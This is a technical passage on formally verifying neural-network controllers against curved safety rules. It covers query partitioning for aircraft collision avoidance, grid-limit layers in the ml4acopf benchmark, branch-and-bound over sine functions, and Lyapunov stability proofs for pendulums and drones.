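Verifiers need the query in normal form, and multiplying it out can make it exponentially longer, as with the ten rectangular obstacles. This kind of query is especially prone to such growth because it describes violations of a rule that lists what is permitted, and a violation must fall outside every permitted case. If each case has three conditions, a violation can fall outside it by failing any one of them. With eight such cases, there are 3⁸, or 6,561, ways to fall outside them all.

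Teuber and colleagues estimated the size of the full expansion with a model counter, a program that counts the solutions of a logical formula without listing them. The counts in the table use the coarsest linear bounds.

| Query | Combinations allowed by "and" and "or" | Combinations left after arithmetic checks | Queries after partitioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 2,400 | 86 | 20 |
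| After "do not climb" | 117.5 million | 9,900 | 1,700 |
| After "climb" | 374.4 billion | 62,500 | 13,100 |
| After "strengthen descent to 2,500" | 39.0 trillion | 66,700 | 19,000 |

Listing 39 trillion combinations at a million per second would take about 15 months, before any verification began. That count is an upper bound on what a rewriting tool would produce. DNNV, an existing tool that expands queries into normal form, might generate fewer, depending on its rewriting rules. Teuber and colleagues could not run it for comparison because it does not accept curved constraints.

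Nearly all of these combinations are impossible. The count treats the conditions as independent, so it includes combinations that require τ to be both below 10 and above 20. Mosaic removes them without listing them. A SAT solver, which handles only the "and"s and "or"s, proposes a combination, and an arithmetic solver checks whether its inequalities can all hold. If they cannot, the solver looks for a small contradictory subset, and Mosaic excludes every combination that contains it. When two conditions contradict each other, a single check rules out a quarter of all true/false assignments. For the query with 39 trillion combinations, Mosaic needed only about 78,500 checks.

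### Partitioning the inputs

Removing contradictions still leaves 66,700 combinations for the largest query. Many cover the same inputs and differ only in which outputs are unsafe. Teuber and colleagues illustrate the resulting waste with a diagram of three input regions and seven unsafe regions. The following example has the same numbers of regions and uses a network with one input x and one output y, where the unsafe outputs depend on x.

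| Input region | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|
| 0 ≤ x < 1 | y < −2, or 0 < y < 1, or y > 3 |
| 1 ≤ x < 2 | y < −1, or y > 2 |
| 2 ≤ x ≤ 3 | y < 0, or y > 4 |

Plain expansion turns this into seven queries, three of which have the same input region, 0 ≤ x < 1. A reachability tool such as nnenum splits an input region into pieces as it propagates the region through the network. If each query produces 1,000 pieces, the tool computes 7,000 in total, including the same 1,000 three times for 0 ≤ x < 1.

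Mosaic instead sends three queries, one per input region, each with the full list of unsafe outputs for that region. The tool computes 3,000 pieces and compares each with two or three unsafe regions. These comparisons take little computation compared with propagating a region through six layers.

To build this partition in general, Mosaic first assigns true or false to each linear condition on the inputs. Each consistent assignment defines one input region. Any two regions differ on at least one condition, so they cannot overlap. For each region, Mosaic then collects the possible combinations of output conditions and sets the curved conditions aside for the exact check.

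Mosaic uses the same linear bounds around each curve throughout the query, so the strip between a curve's lower and upper bounds becomes a region of its own. Suppose one case applies below a curve and another above it. If Mosaic approximated each case separately, it would enlarge both, and both would contain the strip. The verifier would then explore the strip twice, and with many curves this duplication could grow exponentially.

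For the largest collision-avoidance query, excluding contradictions early reduces 39 trillion combinations to 66,700, and grouping those by input region leaves 19,000 queries. The grouping reduces the count by a factor of only about 3.5, but it still saves substantial work because each query requires a run of the neural-network verifier.

### Results for level-flying intruders

Teuber and colleagues analysed eight of the nine situations, leaving out the one in which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict". They assumed that the intruder flies level, up to 8,000 feet above or below the other aircraft, and that the other aircraft climbs or descends at up to 100 feet per second. They also assumed that the two come close in 6 to 40 seconds.

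| Previous advisory | Result | Total time | Counterexample regions | Time to first counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 h | none | – |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 h | none | – |
| Descend | unsafe | 5.45 h | 49,428 | 0.04 h |
| Climb | unsafe | 5.18 h | 34,658 | 0.08 h |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 | unsafe | 4.05 h | 5,360 | 0.97 h |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 | unsafe | 4.89 h | 11,323 | 0.36 h |
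| Strengthen descent to 2,500 | unsafe | 3.66 h | 5,259 | 1.39 h |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 | unsafe | 4.45 h | 7,846 | 0.53 h |

Finding a first violation took about 2 to 83 minutes, and the rest of the time went into finding all the others. The number of regions does not measure how much of the input space is unsafe, because each region is a piece on which the network is linear, and these pieces vary in size.

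In one violation, the pilot is already following an instruction to climb at 1,500 ft/min when the network advises a strengthened descent instead. A near mid-air collision occurs six seconds later.

For "do not climb", the linear approximation alone left spurious counterexamples, and the proof succeeded only after the exact check removed them. Teuber and colleagues conclude that approximation alone, as in the earlier work of Julian and colleagues, is not enough to prove safety. Their result shows this only for the bounds they used, and they do not report whether finer bounds would have removed the spurious counterexamples.

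The two proofs do not show that the whole system is safe. After the network for "do not climb" advises the pilot to descend, the network for "descend" makes the next decision, and that network is unsafe.

The results also exclude the "clear of conflict" advisory, so they do not cover encounters in which a network fails to warn the pilot when it should. This omission is substantial, since 2,605 of the 3,957 counterexamples in the earlier study by Julian and colleagues involved this advisory. Teuber and colleagues left it out for the same reasons as Jeannin and colleagues, whose envelope they used.

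The safety proofs also depend on the assumption that the intruder flies level. When Teuber and colleagues let it climb or descend, a partial search found counterexamples even for the two networks they had proved safe. A required climb rate could then be absolute or relative to the intruder's, two readings that are the same when the intruder flies level. They chose the relative reading.

### Slicing the region by hand

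Before Mosaic, Julian and colleagues prepared the unsafe regions by hand for Reluplex, an early SMT-based verifier that accepts only linear constraints. They used a more forgiving rule, which allows for later changes of advice. An advisory is acceptable if the pilot could follow it for one second and then still avoid the intruder with either the strongest climb or the strongest descent. The network makes a mistake if it issues an advisory that fails this test when another would have passed. For a single advisory, the region where issuing it is a mistake is curved and non-convex.

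To make the unsafe region linear, they divided the pilot's climb rate into 100 ranges of 2 feet per second and used the worst rate in each range. They then replaced the parabolas with chords or tangents, whichever enlarged the region. Finally, they cut the region into narrow slices of time, each with one straight lower and one straight upper bound on the intruder's altitude. This produced 42,032 queries. Reluplex took 11 hours on nine threads and found a counterexample for about 9% of them.

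Because Reluplex returns only one counterexample per query, the total depends on how the user slices the region. For the network that follows "clear of conflict", the first run produced 456 counterexamples and a second run, with different slices, produced 1,476. In the second run, Julian and colleagues also compared line segments between 0.125 and 2 seconds long, with bounds that either enlarged or shrank the unsafe region. The number of counterexamples was the same every time, they think because most counterexamples lie near the straight parts of the boundary.

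Excluding "clear of conflict" advice, this method found 117 counterexamples after "do not climb" and 200 after "do not descend", the two cases that Teuber and colleagues later proved safe. The results don't necessarily contradict each other, because the two studies used different rules, the later proofs cover only level-flying intruders, and Julian and colleagues had no exact check to remove spurious counterexamples.

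Some of their counterexamples were almost impossible to avoid. In certain encounters, the region where "climb" is wrong and the region where "descend" is wrong touch at a single point, and no other advisory is acceptable nearby. The network would have to switch between the two advisories at exactly that point, which no trained network can do reliably. Julian and colleagues propose relaxing the requirement so that the network has to switch only where at least two advisories are acceptable. The cruise-control rule had a similar problem at the edge of the safe set, where it allowed only exactly full braking.

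### Following the encounter step by step

The rule is curved because one formula covers everything that can happen after the pilot receives the advice. Julian and Kochenderfer avoided the curve by following the encounter one second at a time. They divided the inputs into 653,600 boxes and used the verifier Reluval to determine which advisories each network could issue in each box. This took 52.5 million queries but only 5.54 hours of processor time. They then computed which boxes the aircraft could reach next. After that, they only had to check whether a reachable box touched the flat band within 100 feet of the pilot's altitude once the aircraft were close horizontally.

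For their smaller networks, with five layers of 25 units, they proved that a level-flying intruder would never cause a near mid-air collision. The set of reachable boxes stopped changing 29 seconds after the aircraft came close, so the guarantee has no time limit. It also covers "clear of conflict" advice, but requires the pilot's acceleration to stay within set limits. The proof still worked when the acceleration could differ from its assumed value by 5 ft/s², but failed at 6 ft/s². At 5 ft/s², the smallest separation when the aircraft came close fell from 390 feet to 101.

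The system may be safe even when a proof of this kind fails, because the boxes may include states that the aircraft cannot reach. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed the pilot to respond up to three seconds late, many collisions appeared reachable. The network kept reversing its advice while the pilot was still acting on an older instruction. Preventing a second reversal made the proof succeed again.

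Julian and Kochenderfer's positive result and the six unsafe verdicts of Teuber and colleagues concern different networks and different starting points. Julian and Kochenderfer began with intruders at the edge of the system's range and followed only what could happen from there. Teuber and colleagues considered every state in the invariant. The network gives bad advice in the states where they found violations, but it might never let the aircraft enter some of those states.

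A companion system advises pilots to turn, so the aircraft follow curved paths. Julian and Kochenderfer found that polar coordinates gave loose bounds, so they trained new networks on Cartesian coordinates, as Mandal and colleagues did for the docking spacecraft. The analysis needed 74.1 million boxes and 227 hours of processor time. It proved a separation of 1,046 feet, but only for aircraft that followed the assumed turn rates exactly.

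### Boxes, critical states and lookup tables

*Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight* (Genin, Papusha and colleagues, 2021) studies a simpler problem in which a network sets a single acceleration. According to the abstract of a talk, *A Method for Formal Verification of Neural Network Collision Avoidance Controller*, the method first identifies the critical states, in which the controller's choice determines whether the aircraft will be safe later. It then checks the controller exhaustively on those states and uses reachability analysis to extend the guarantee to a large part of the rest.

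Teuber and colleagues tested a box approximation on cruise control. They took it from Genin and colleagues, who, they note, acknowledged that it was incomplete. Boxes fit a sloping boundary poorly unless they are very small, so an accurate approximation needs many of them. Genin and colleagues did not publish running times for their aircraft network.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) instead avoids curved regions. It pairs a collision-avoidance network with a small lookup table that corrects the network wherever its decision differs from the original table. The original table has finitely many entries, so engineers can check that the combined system agrees with every one. This check doesn't show that the original table's advice is safe, and Jeannin and colleagues found faults in the original proposal for ACAS X.

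### How the cost grows

Let M be the number of conditions in a query, N the number of ReLU units and I the number of network inputs. Teuber and colleagues give Mosaic's worst-case running time as growing in proportion to

2^(M + N + 2^I),

compared with 2^(M + 2^(N + I)) for an exact polynomial solver that receives the whole network as a formula. With 112 conditions, 270 units and the three inputs that vary when the intruder flies level, the first exponent is 390. The second is 112 + 2²⁷³, a number with 83 digits.

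Even 2³⁹⁰ steps would be infeasible, so running times of a few hours are possible only because these queries are far from the worst case. Most combinations of conditions are contradictory, many ReLUs stay on or off throughout an input region, and the exact solver is usually fast with three unknowns. These properties may not hold for another network or rule.

Teuber and colleagues compare their 270 units with the sizes reached in other work. They cite recent work outside control that proved properties over a network's whole input range for up to 100 units, and work in similar control settings that proved properties over unlimited time for at most 30 units.

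An additional input can add substantial computation even if the network stays the same size. Letting the intruder climb or descend adds a fourth unknown to every exact check and raises the term 2^I from 8 to 16. It also adds a dimension to the input space the verifier has to search.

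## Writing power-grid limits into the network itself

Mosaic cuts the safety rule into linear pieces, and Julian and colleagues did so by hand. A different approach changes the network instead, appending the rule as extra layers so that the query stays linear. The last layer outputs a number that measures how far a prediction exceeds a limit, and the unsafe region is the half-space of values above some threshold. Researchers have used this approach for electricity grids, whose physical limits contain squares, products and sines.

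### From a disc to a single threshold

In the first section's example, a small vehicle had to obey a speed limit of 3 metres per second, or y₁² + y₂² ≤ 9. Instead of drawing a polygon, the user can add a layer that computes the squared distance from the disc's centre,

s = y₁² + y₂²,

and ask whether any permitted input gives s > 9. This is one linear constraint on one output, and it describes the disc exactly. The curve is now inside the network, where bound propagation can enclose it between straight lines.

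Simple bounds put y₁ between 0 and 3 and y₂ between −2 and 2. Over these ranges, the chord above y₁² is 3y₁ and the chord above y₂² is the constant 4, so s ≤ 9 + 4 = 13, which is too loose to prove the rule. The verifier then splits the problem by whether each of the two ReLUs is on or off. If both are on, y₁ = 2x₁ and y₂ = 2x₂, so both are at most 2 in absolute value and s ≤ 8. If only one is on, y₁ and y₂ have the same absolute value, at most 2, so s ≤ 8. If both are off, s = 0. Since s ≤ 8 in every case, the rule holds.

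The same layer works for a keep-out zone, where the inside of the disc is unsafe, and the user only has to reverse the inequality. The verifier chooses the line on the correct side. With polygons, the user has to remember whether the polygon belongs inside or outside the circle, and a mistake can make the query unsound.

Extra layers can also express "and" and "or", because max(a, b) = a + max(0, b − a) needs only one ReLU. In the first section's example, the permitted positions lie outside ten rectangles, and that condition expanded into 1,048,576 alternatives. When the condition is written as layers, three ReLUs per rectangle find the largest of the four distances beyond its sides, and nine more ReLUs find the smallest of the ten results. A position is permitted if this smallest result is at least zero. The verifier may still have to split on these 39 ReLUs, but only where its bounds are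 too loose.

A restriction on the inputs, like this one, becomes a second output that the query also constrains. One of the contest benchmarks that Kaulen and colleagues describe does this. It turns logic puzzles into networks whose second output is positive whenever any input is not exactly 0 or 1, so the query requires that output to be zero or less.

Another option is to put layers in front of the network. The formulas x₁ = r cos t and x₂ = r sin t produce a disc of inputs when r runs from 0 to 1 and t from 0 to 2π, so the verifier can work with a rectangle of values for r and t. The contest's distribution-shift benchmark similarly places an image generator in front of a digit classifier, and the verifier searches a small region of the generator's inputs instead of a box of pixel values.

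### The grid benchmark

Grid operators repeatedly solve AC optimal power flow, the problem of finding the cheapest way to run generators while meeting demand and not overloading any line. The equations are nonlinear and take time to solve, so researchers train neural networks to predict the solution. The ml4acopf benchmark, from Georgia Tech and Los Alamos National Laboratory, tests how badly these predictions can violate the grid's limits.

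A bus is a point where lines, generators and loads meet. The voltage at each bus has a magnitude v and an angle θ, which describes the timing of its wave relative to the others. On a line without losses, the active power flowing from bus i to bus j is

p = vᵢvⱼ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ)/X,

where X is a property of the line called its reactance. Losses add cosines and squared voltages. A similar formula gives the reactive power q, which moves back and forth in each cycle without doing work.

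The benchmark checks four kinds of limit. Two are ranges, one for the generators' output and one for the voltage magnitudes. The third is the thermal limit, which caps the power on each line. Its standard form is p² + q² ≤ S², a disc like the vehicle's speed limit. The fourth is power balance, which requires the net power at each bus to equal the flows on its lines.

Power balance is an equation, so its exact solutions form a curved surface with no thickness. A trained network's output will almost never lie exactly on that surface, so the benchmark allows a small mismatch. According to the documentation of AI4OPT's *ml4acopf benchmark* (2023), a typical rule limits the mismatch at each bus to 1% of its load or 0.001, whichever is larger. The safe set is then a thin curved shell, which would be very hard to approximate with flat faces.

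The documentation describes a 14-bus grid with 5 generators, 11 loads and 20 lines. The merged network has 186 outputs and 22 inputs, which are the active and reactive demand of each load.

| Output | Number |
|---|---|
| Active and reactive power of each generator | 10 |
| Voltage magnitude and angle at each bus | 28 |
| Active and reactive flow at both ends of each line | 80 |
| Thermal-limit violation at both ends of each line | 40 |
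| Active and reactive power mismatch at each bus | 28 |

A mismatch can be too high or too low, so the balance rule for all 14 buses becomes 56 alternatives with one linear constraint each. Kaulen and colleagues list networks with 4,000 to 680,000 parameters and up to 402 inputs. Under the same scheme, 402 inputs would correspond to 201 loads.

The part of the network that predicts the solution contains only matrix multiplications and ReLUs. The added part, which computes the violations, contains sigmoids, squares, sines and cosines. This part is inside the network because the query format had no trigonometric functions, and VNN-LIB 2.0 still has none.

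Each query starts from a demand pattern with a known feasible solution and lets the loads vary around it. The designers adjusted the size of this variation and the violation threshold until a simple gradient search no longer found violations easily. Most queries are therefore probably safe. The thresholds also partly reflect what the trained networks can achieve, and an operator might need stricter ones.

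### Straight lines around a sine

Linear bound propagation works back from the violation to the inputs. To find an upper limit on the violation, it replaces each added nonlinear term with a linear upper bound and each subtracted one with a linear lower bound. It first needs a range for the inputs of every sine, square or product, which it gets from earlier rounds of the same procedure.

Between 0 and π, the sine curve bends downwards, so a chord lies below it and a tangent above. Between π and 2π, their positions are reversed. If the range contains both kinds of bend, a valid line must stay above or below the whole curve, so it fits less closely. From −π to π, the tightest pair of lines is about 1.37 apart, although the sine only varies between −1 and 1. Over many periods, the best lines are almost flat, near 1 and −1, and give almost no information about how the output depends on the input.

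A small example shows how this affects a grid. Suppose power reaches a bus on one line and leaves on an identical one, and the bus has no load or generator of its own. With voltages of 1 and reactances of 0.1, the mismatch is

10 sin α − 10 sin β,

where α and β are the angle differences along the two lines. Suppose also that the network always predicts equal values for α and β, somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7 radians. The true mismatch is always zero. But the verifier puts a tangent above the first sine and a chord below the second, and these lines are up to 0.0107 apart. It can therefore prove only that the mismatch is at most 0.107, about a hundred times the tolerance of 0.001.

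Halving the range cuts the error to roughly a quarter. After three halvings, the worst of the eight pieces still has an error of about 0.002. After a fourth, the worst error is about 0.0005, and the verifier can prove the rule on all 16 pieces.

In a full grid, the verifier also has to multiply each sine by two voltages. It bounds these products with planes, as in the pendulum example, which adds error to that of the sine. The errors from all the lines at a bus then add up in that bus's balance equation.

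### Choosing where to split

Earlier versions of α,β-CROWN could split only ReLUs. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extended the tool to other functions with a method called GenBaB. A ReLU is linear on either side of zero, so zero is the obvious place to split it. A sine remains curved after any split, so the verifier has to choose a point and may have to split the same range again.

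GenBaB applies branch and bound to any query that bound propagation alone cannot resolve. At each step, it splits the range of one of the network's intermediate values into two parts, and a GPU processes many of the resulting subproblems in parallel.

GenBaB searches for the cut that minimizes the total area between the upper and lower lines on both sides. For a sine whose input runs from 0 to 3π/2, or about 4.71, the area between the tightest possible lines is about 5.7 before any cut. Cutting in the middle, at 2.36, reduces it to 1.9, but cutting near 1.65 reduces it to 1.2. The middle is worse here because it leaves most of the sine's arch in one piece.

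Solving this problem at every step would be slow, so GenBaB computes the best cuts in advance for many pairs of end points and stores them in a table. During verification it looks up the nearest pair, or cuts in the middle if the table has no valid entry. GenBaB needs to build the table only once per network, which took 112 seconds for networks with sine units and about 12 minutes for two kinds of network that contain products.

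GenBaB must also choose which of the network's many ranges to cut. It estimates how much each cut would improve the final bound, because trying each one would require a full round of bound propagation. During the first round, it saves linear bounds that express each intermediate value directly in terms of the network's inputs. To score a cut to one value's range, it updates only the lines that bound the functions that use that value, then substitutes the saved bounds to express the result in terms of the inputs. An older method for ReLU networks stops after one layer and discards the remaining linear terms, which makes its estimates less accurate.

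The score also accounts for values that feed several functions. This should help with grids, where the voltage at a bus appears in the formula for every line connected to it, so one cut can tighten many bounds.

Shi and colleagues tested the two choices separately on image classifiers, using images for which the simplest bounds had failed and a gradient attack had found no violation. On a network with four layers of 100 sine units, α,β-CROWN proved 4 of 100 cases without splitting. It proved 9 when it used a version of the older method to choose the range and split it in the middle. The new way of choosing the range raised this to 56, and adding the table of cuts raised it to 60. On this network, the choice of range mattered far more than the choice of point. But on a network with four layers of 500 GeLU units, a smooth relative of the ReLU, the older method and the full new one both proved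 39 cases.

### Results on the grid

Shi and colleagues ran GenBaB on the 23 grid queries from the 2023 contest. A gradient attack found a violation in one, and GenBaB proved the other 22.

| What the verifier splits | Queries proved, out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 |
| ReLUs only, with an earlier selection method | 18 |
| ReLUs only, with GenBaB's selection method | 21 |
| All nonlinear functions | 22 |

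GenBaB settled every query, but splitting the curved functions accounts for only one of the 22 proofs. Most of the gain over plain bound propagation came from splitting ReLUs and choosing well which ones to split. Splitting the curved functions probably added little because the loads vary only slightly in each query, so each sine or product covers a short range on which it is almost straight. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well GenBaB would handle a grid over a wide range of demand.

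The 2025 contest used a larger set of 69 queries, a count inferred from the contest's percentages. The six-hour limit per benchmark allowed an average of about five minutes per query. Kaulen and colleagues report results for four of the seven tools.

| Tool | Reported safe | Violations found | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 58 | 5 | 91.3% |
| SobolBox | 54 | 3 | 82.6% |
| PyRAT | 36 | 3 | 56.5% |
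| NNV | 17 | 0 | 24.6% |

SobolBox came second, but it only samples the network, so its 54 "safe" answers are not proofs. They may all be correct, since no other tool found a counterexample to any of them. On the benchmark built from logic puzzles, where the right answers are known in advance, SobolBox answered 43 of the 100 queries, and the organisers penalised 33 of those answers. α,β-CROWN was well ahead of the other tools that attempt proofs, and it left six queries open. The totals do not show whether curved functions or network size made those six difficult.

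The grid scores were the same whether the organisers required counterexamples to be exact or allowed an error of one in a million. None of the violations that the tools reported therefore depended on rounding, although rounding did affect other benchmarks that year.

*GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models* (2023) describes earlier work that took up to five hours to compute the exact worst violation of such networks, even for small power systems. Proving that violations stay below a threshold is often enough for a safety check, but it is an easier task than finding the exact worst case, so the times are not directly comparable.

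### Unsupported functions and undecided queries

If the rule is inside the network, the user does not have to build flat approximations by hand, which would be a lot of work for a grid. The balance equation for a bus with three lines depends on the voltage magnitudes and angles of four buses, or eight variables. As the docking example showed, the number of flat faces needed for a given accuracy grows very quickly with the number of variables. Bound propagation needs only a pair of lines or planes for each sine, square or product, and computes them automatically.

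But the verifier must then support every function that the rule uses. The exact methods in tools such as nnenum require a piecewise-linear network, so they cannot be used once the network contains a sine. Users can instead replace the curved function with a ReLU network that approximates it. The α,β-CROWN team did this in another contest benchmark, on the stability of a quadrotor drone, by replacing the equations of motion with a small ReLU network. But a proof about the approximation covers the real system only if the user also bounds the approximation error and allows for it in the threshold.

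The verifier may also leave a query undecided. If every permitted input keeps the violation below the threshold by some margin, enough splitting will in principle prove it, though the number of pieces can grow exponentially. If the worst violation just reaches the threshold, even very short lines may leave a small error that prevents a proof. Mosaic's exact check can settle such cases for polynomial rules with a few inputs, but it does not cover sines, and even the smallest grid has 22 inputs, compared with two or three in the cruise-control and aircraft examples.

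### Checking a file that nobody deploys

Roy and colleagues also object that users of the old format had to merge several networks into one file before verifying them, so the file they verified was not the set of files they deployed. The same mismatch arises when grid limits are added to a network as extra layers. A grid operator would use only the part that predicts the solution, while the verifier checks that part together with the layers that measure violations.

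Those layers are also harder to inspect than a written rule. A reader can easily check a short formula such as y₁² + y₂² > 9, but checking the grid benchmark means reading a computation that contains the data for every line and bus. If someone enters the wrong reactance for a line or reverses a sign, the verifier can return a valid proof of the wrong property.

The risk grows as more is merged into the file. In the contest benchmark cersyve, each file contains a controller, the motion of the system it controls, the safety constraints and a trained safety certificate, and the query is just two inequalities on the outputs.

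Engineers can reduce the risk by removing the added layers and confirming that what remains matches the deployed network exactly. They can also compare the added layers' results with an independent power-flow program's results on a range of inputs. This comparison is only a test, but the added layers contain known physical formulas and no trained weights, so mistakes in them are easier to find than mistakes in the network's behaviour.

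## Proving stability inside a curved region

In the grid benchmark, the limits are curved but the allowed demands fill a box. In a stability proof, the set of inputs is curved too. A controller is stable if it brings a system back to a target state, such as a drone hovering level, and keeps it there. Most controllers can do this only from some starting states. The proof covers a region whose boundary is defined by a function, which engineers often train together with the controller.

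### A quantity that falls at every step

A pendulum with friction comes to rest because it keeps losing energy. In 1892 Aleksandr Lyapunov generalised this idea. A Lyapunov function V gives each state a number, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If V keeps falling towards zero, the system approaches the target. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, require

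V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x),

where x is the current state, x′ is the next one and κ is a fixed rate. With κ = 0.1, V has to fall by at least 10% per step.

This condition rarely holds everywhere, because a drone that has tipped too far may crash whatever its controller does. Checking it on an arbitrary patch of states isn't enough, since the system could leave the patch and reach states where V rises. Engineers therefore use a level set, the set of all states where V is below some value ρ. If V falls from every state in this set, the next state also has V below ρ, so the system stays inside and the set is an invariant. For cruise control, people had worked out the invariant by hand, but here training produces the set and the verifier must prove that it is invariant.

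If V is quadratic, its level sets are ellipsoids, which are curved but convex. If V is a network, its level sets can be non-convex. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) notes that Lyapunov functions need not be convex. A verifier such as α,β-CROWN takes a box as its input set.

### Replacing the level set with a box

Earlier methods first proved that V decreases everywhere in a box B, then took the largest level set that fits inside B. This requires V to decrease even in the corners of the box, which the final guarantee doesn't cover. It also makes the certified region smaller than necessary, because the level set can only grow until it touches one wall.

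Yang and colleagues instead ask the verifier to prove that every state x in the box satisfies at least one of two conditions:

V(x) ≥ ρ,  or  V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) with x′ in B.

A state outside the level set satisfies the first condition, so the verifier only needs to check that V decreases for states inside it. Requiring x′ to stay in the box is necessary because the system moves in jumps and could otherwise land outside the box, where V may also be low but the verifier has not checked what happens next. The certified region is the part of the level set inside the box, and it may touch the box's boundary.

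The paper's example is a point in the plane whose coordinates shrink by 10% per step. V is the point's squared distance from the origin, and the region is the square from −1 to 1 on each axis. The two-step method certifies the largest disc that fits inside the square, which covers 79% of the square's area, while the new condition certifies the whole square. In eight dimensions, the corresponding ball would fill only 1.6% of the box.

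The verifier takes the controller, the equations of motion and V as a single computation, much as it takes the grid limits as extra layers. A piece of the box is verified if the verifier's bounds show that one of the two conditions holds throughout it. Otherwise, the verifier splits the piece in two. It doesn't need to prove that V is positive away from the target, because V is constructed that way.

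### A one-dimensional example

Suppose that a system with its controller moves from x to

x′ = x(1 + x²)/2.

The system converges to zero when it starts between −1 and 1, but diverges when it starts with |x| > 1. With V = x² and κ = 0.19, the condition becomes x′² ≤ 0.81x², which holds exactly when x² ≤ 0.8, or |x| ≤ 0.894. The two-step method fails on a box from −1.2 to 1.2 because V rises at x = 1.1. With ρ = 0.64, the new condition holds on the whole box and certifies all states with |x| < 0.8.

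The example shows which pieces are hard to prove, although in one dimension a level set like this is an interval, which a user could give to the verifier directly. The table uses plain interval bounds. A piece passes if the smallest x² is at least 0.64, or if the largest x′² is no more than 0.81 times the smallest x².

| Range of x | Smallest x² | Largest x′² | 0.81 × smallest x² | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
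| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.52 | proved, outside the level set |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.40 | undecided |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.40 | undecided |
| 0.75 to 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.46 | proved, V falls |
| 0.7 to 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.40 | proved, V falls |
| 0 to 0.1 | 0 | 0.003 | 0 | undecided |

The piece from 0.7 to 0.9 crosses the boundary of the level set. Every state in it satisfies one of the two conditions, but neither condition holds for the whole piece, so even perfect bounds would not verify the piece. Splitting it at 0.8 solves the problem here. In two or more dimensions, the boundary is usually curved or slanted, and no finite set of boxes can match it exactly.

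The proof can still succeed because V also falls slightly beyond the level set, up to |x| = 0.894. Both conditions hold in the band between 0.8 and 0.894, so a small enough piece that straddles the boundary passes because V falls throughout it. Raising ρ towards 0.8 to certify more states narrows the band, so the pieces have to shrink too. Halving their width doubles the number of pieces along the boundary in two dimensions and multiplies it by 128 in eight. Yang and colleagues search for the largest provable ρ by bisection, which brings them close to this difficult case.

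The target itself is also hard to verify. On a piece from 0 to h, the largest x′² is about h²/4, while the lower bound on 0.81x² is zero, so the interval check fails however small h is. A piece that starts above zero passes only if its upper end is less than about 1.8 times its lower end. The pieces would therefore have to keep shrinking towards zero and would never reach it.

A different V can reduce the number of pieces needed. With V = |x| and κ = 0.1, the condition on x is the same as before. On the piece from 0 to 0.8, the chord above x′ is 0.82x, which is below the required 0.9x, so a single piece is enough. This works only if the verifier splits at zero, where |x| has a kink. Yang and colleagues changed α,β-CROWN's splitting rule to favour splits at the target.

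Other methods treat the target separately. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* verifies its conditions outside an excluded set. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) checks the region between two values of V and can move one of them during a run when it finds a counterexample. If a method skips the states around the target, its proof can show that the system gets close to the target but does not establish whether it settles there.

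*Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) fills this gap with a separate calculation near the target. It divides out the power of the distance to the target that makes both sides zero there. In the example, dividing x′² − 0.81x² by x² leaves (1 + x²)²/4 − 0.81, which is −0.56 at the target and stays negative nearby. A solver then has to check only the outer shell, and the paper uses both dReal and α,β-CROWN for this.

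### Pendulums, vehicles and drones

Yang and colleagues certified five systems. In two of them, the controller receives only sensor readings, and a second network, called an observer, estimates the full state. The proof must then cover every combination of true state and estimation error, which doubles the number of variables. The network columns show the number of units in each layer.

| System | Variables | Lyapunov function | Controller | Observer | Verification time |
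|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, full state | 2 | network, 16-16-8 | 8-8-8-8 | none | 33 s |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | network, 16-16-8 | 8-8-8-8 | none | 39 s |
| Planar quadrotor, full state | 6 | quadratic | 8-8 | none | 1.1 h |
| Pendulum, angle only | 4 | quadratic | 8-8-8 | 8-8 | 94 s |
| Planar quadrotor, lidar only | 8 | quadratic | 8-8 | 8-8 | 8.9 h |

For these small networks, the number of variables affects the running time much more than network size does, and Yang and colleagues name it as the main remaining limit. Their proofs also assume that the model of the motion is exact and that only the starting state is uncertain.

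The certified regions appear only as plots, without volumes, so the boxes give only upper limits on their size. For the first pendulum, the box reaches 12 in both angle and angular velocity. For the quadrotor with lidar, which cruises one metre above the ground, the box allows height errors of only 10 centimetres and tilts of up to 36 degrees. In simulations, the quadrotor recovered from most states outside the certified region, so the proof probably covers only some of the states the controller can recover from.

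An earlier SMT-based method by Chang and colleagues (2019) searched for certified regions within discs of radius 6 for the pendulum and 1.5 for the vehicle, each about a fifth the area of the corresponding box. In the published plots, the new regions contain those from this method and two other earlier ones. Some of this gain comes from better training and a larger search area, but the reformulation also helps by itself. When Yang and colleagues applied the reformulation to controllers and Lyapunov functions that Wu and colleagues (2023) had trained, it certified larger regions than the original check.

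The earlier SMT-based work did not reliably scale beyond two variables. Wu and colleagues reached four using mixed-integer programming. On their four-variable model of a pole balanced on a cart, their verifier took 448 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 129. On the simple pendulum, their verifier was slightly faster, taking 7.8 seconds to α,β-CROWN's 11.3, most of which was startup time.

Wu and colleagues had also reported a proof for a six-variable aircraft model, but Yang and colleagues found a mistake in the code. The proof was supposed to skip only a small box around the target, where every variable is below 0.1 in absolute value, but the code skipped every state in which any one variable was that small. This left out about 47% of the region. After Wu and colleagues corrected the code, training no longer succeeded on this model. A sound verifier cannot catch this kind of mistake, just as it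 cannot catch a wrong reactance in the grid benchmark.

For the quadrotors, the two-step method failed before verification because searches for counterexamples during training always found a state in the box where V did not fall. With the new condition, the searches eventually found no such state. Yang and colleagues searched by gradient descent and ran the verifier only after training, whereas earlier methods ran a computationally intensive solver in every round of training.

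### Clipping away the finished part of a box

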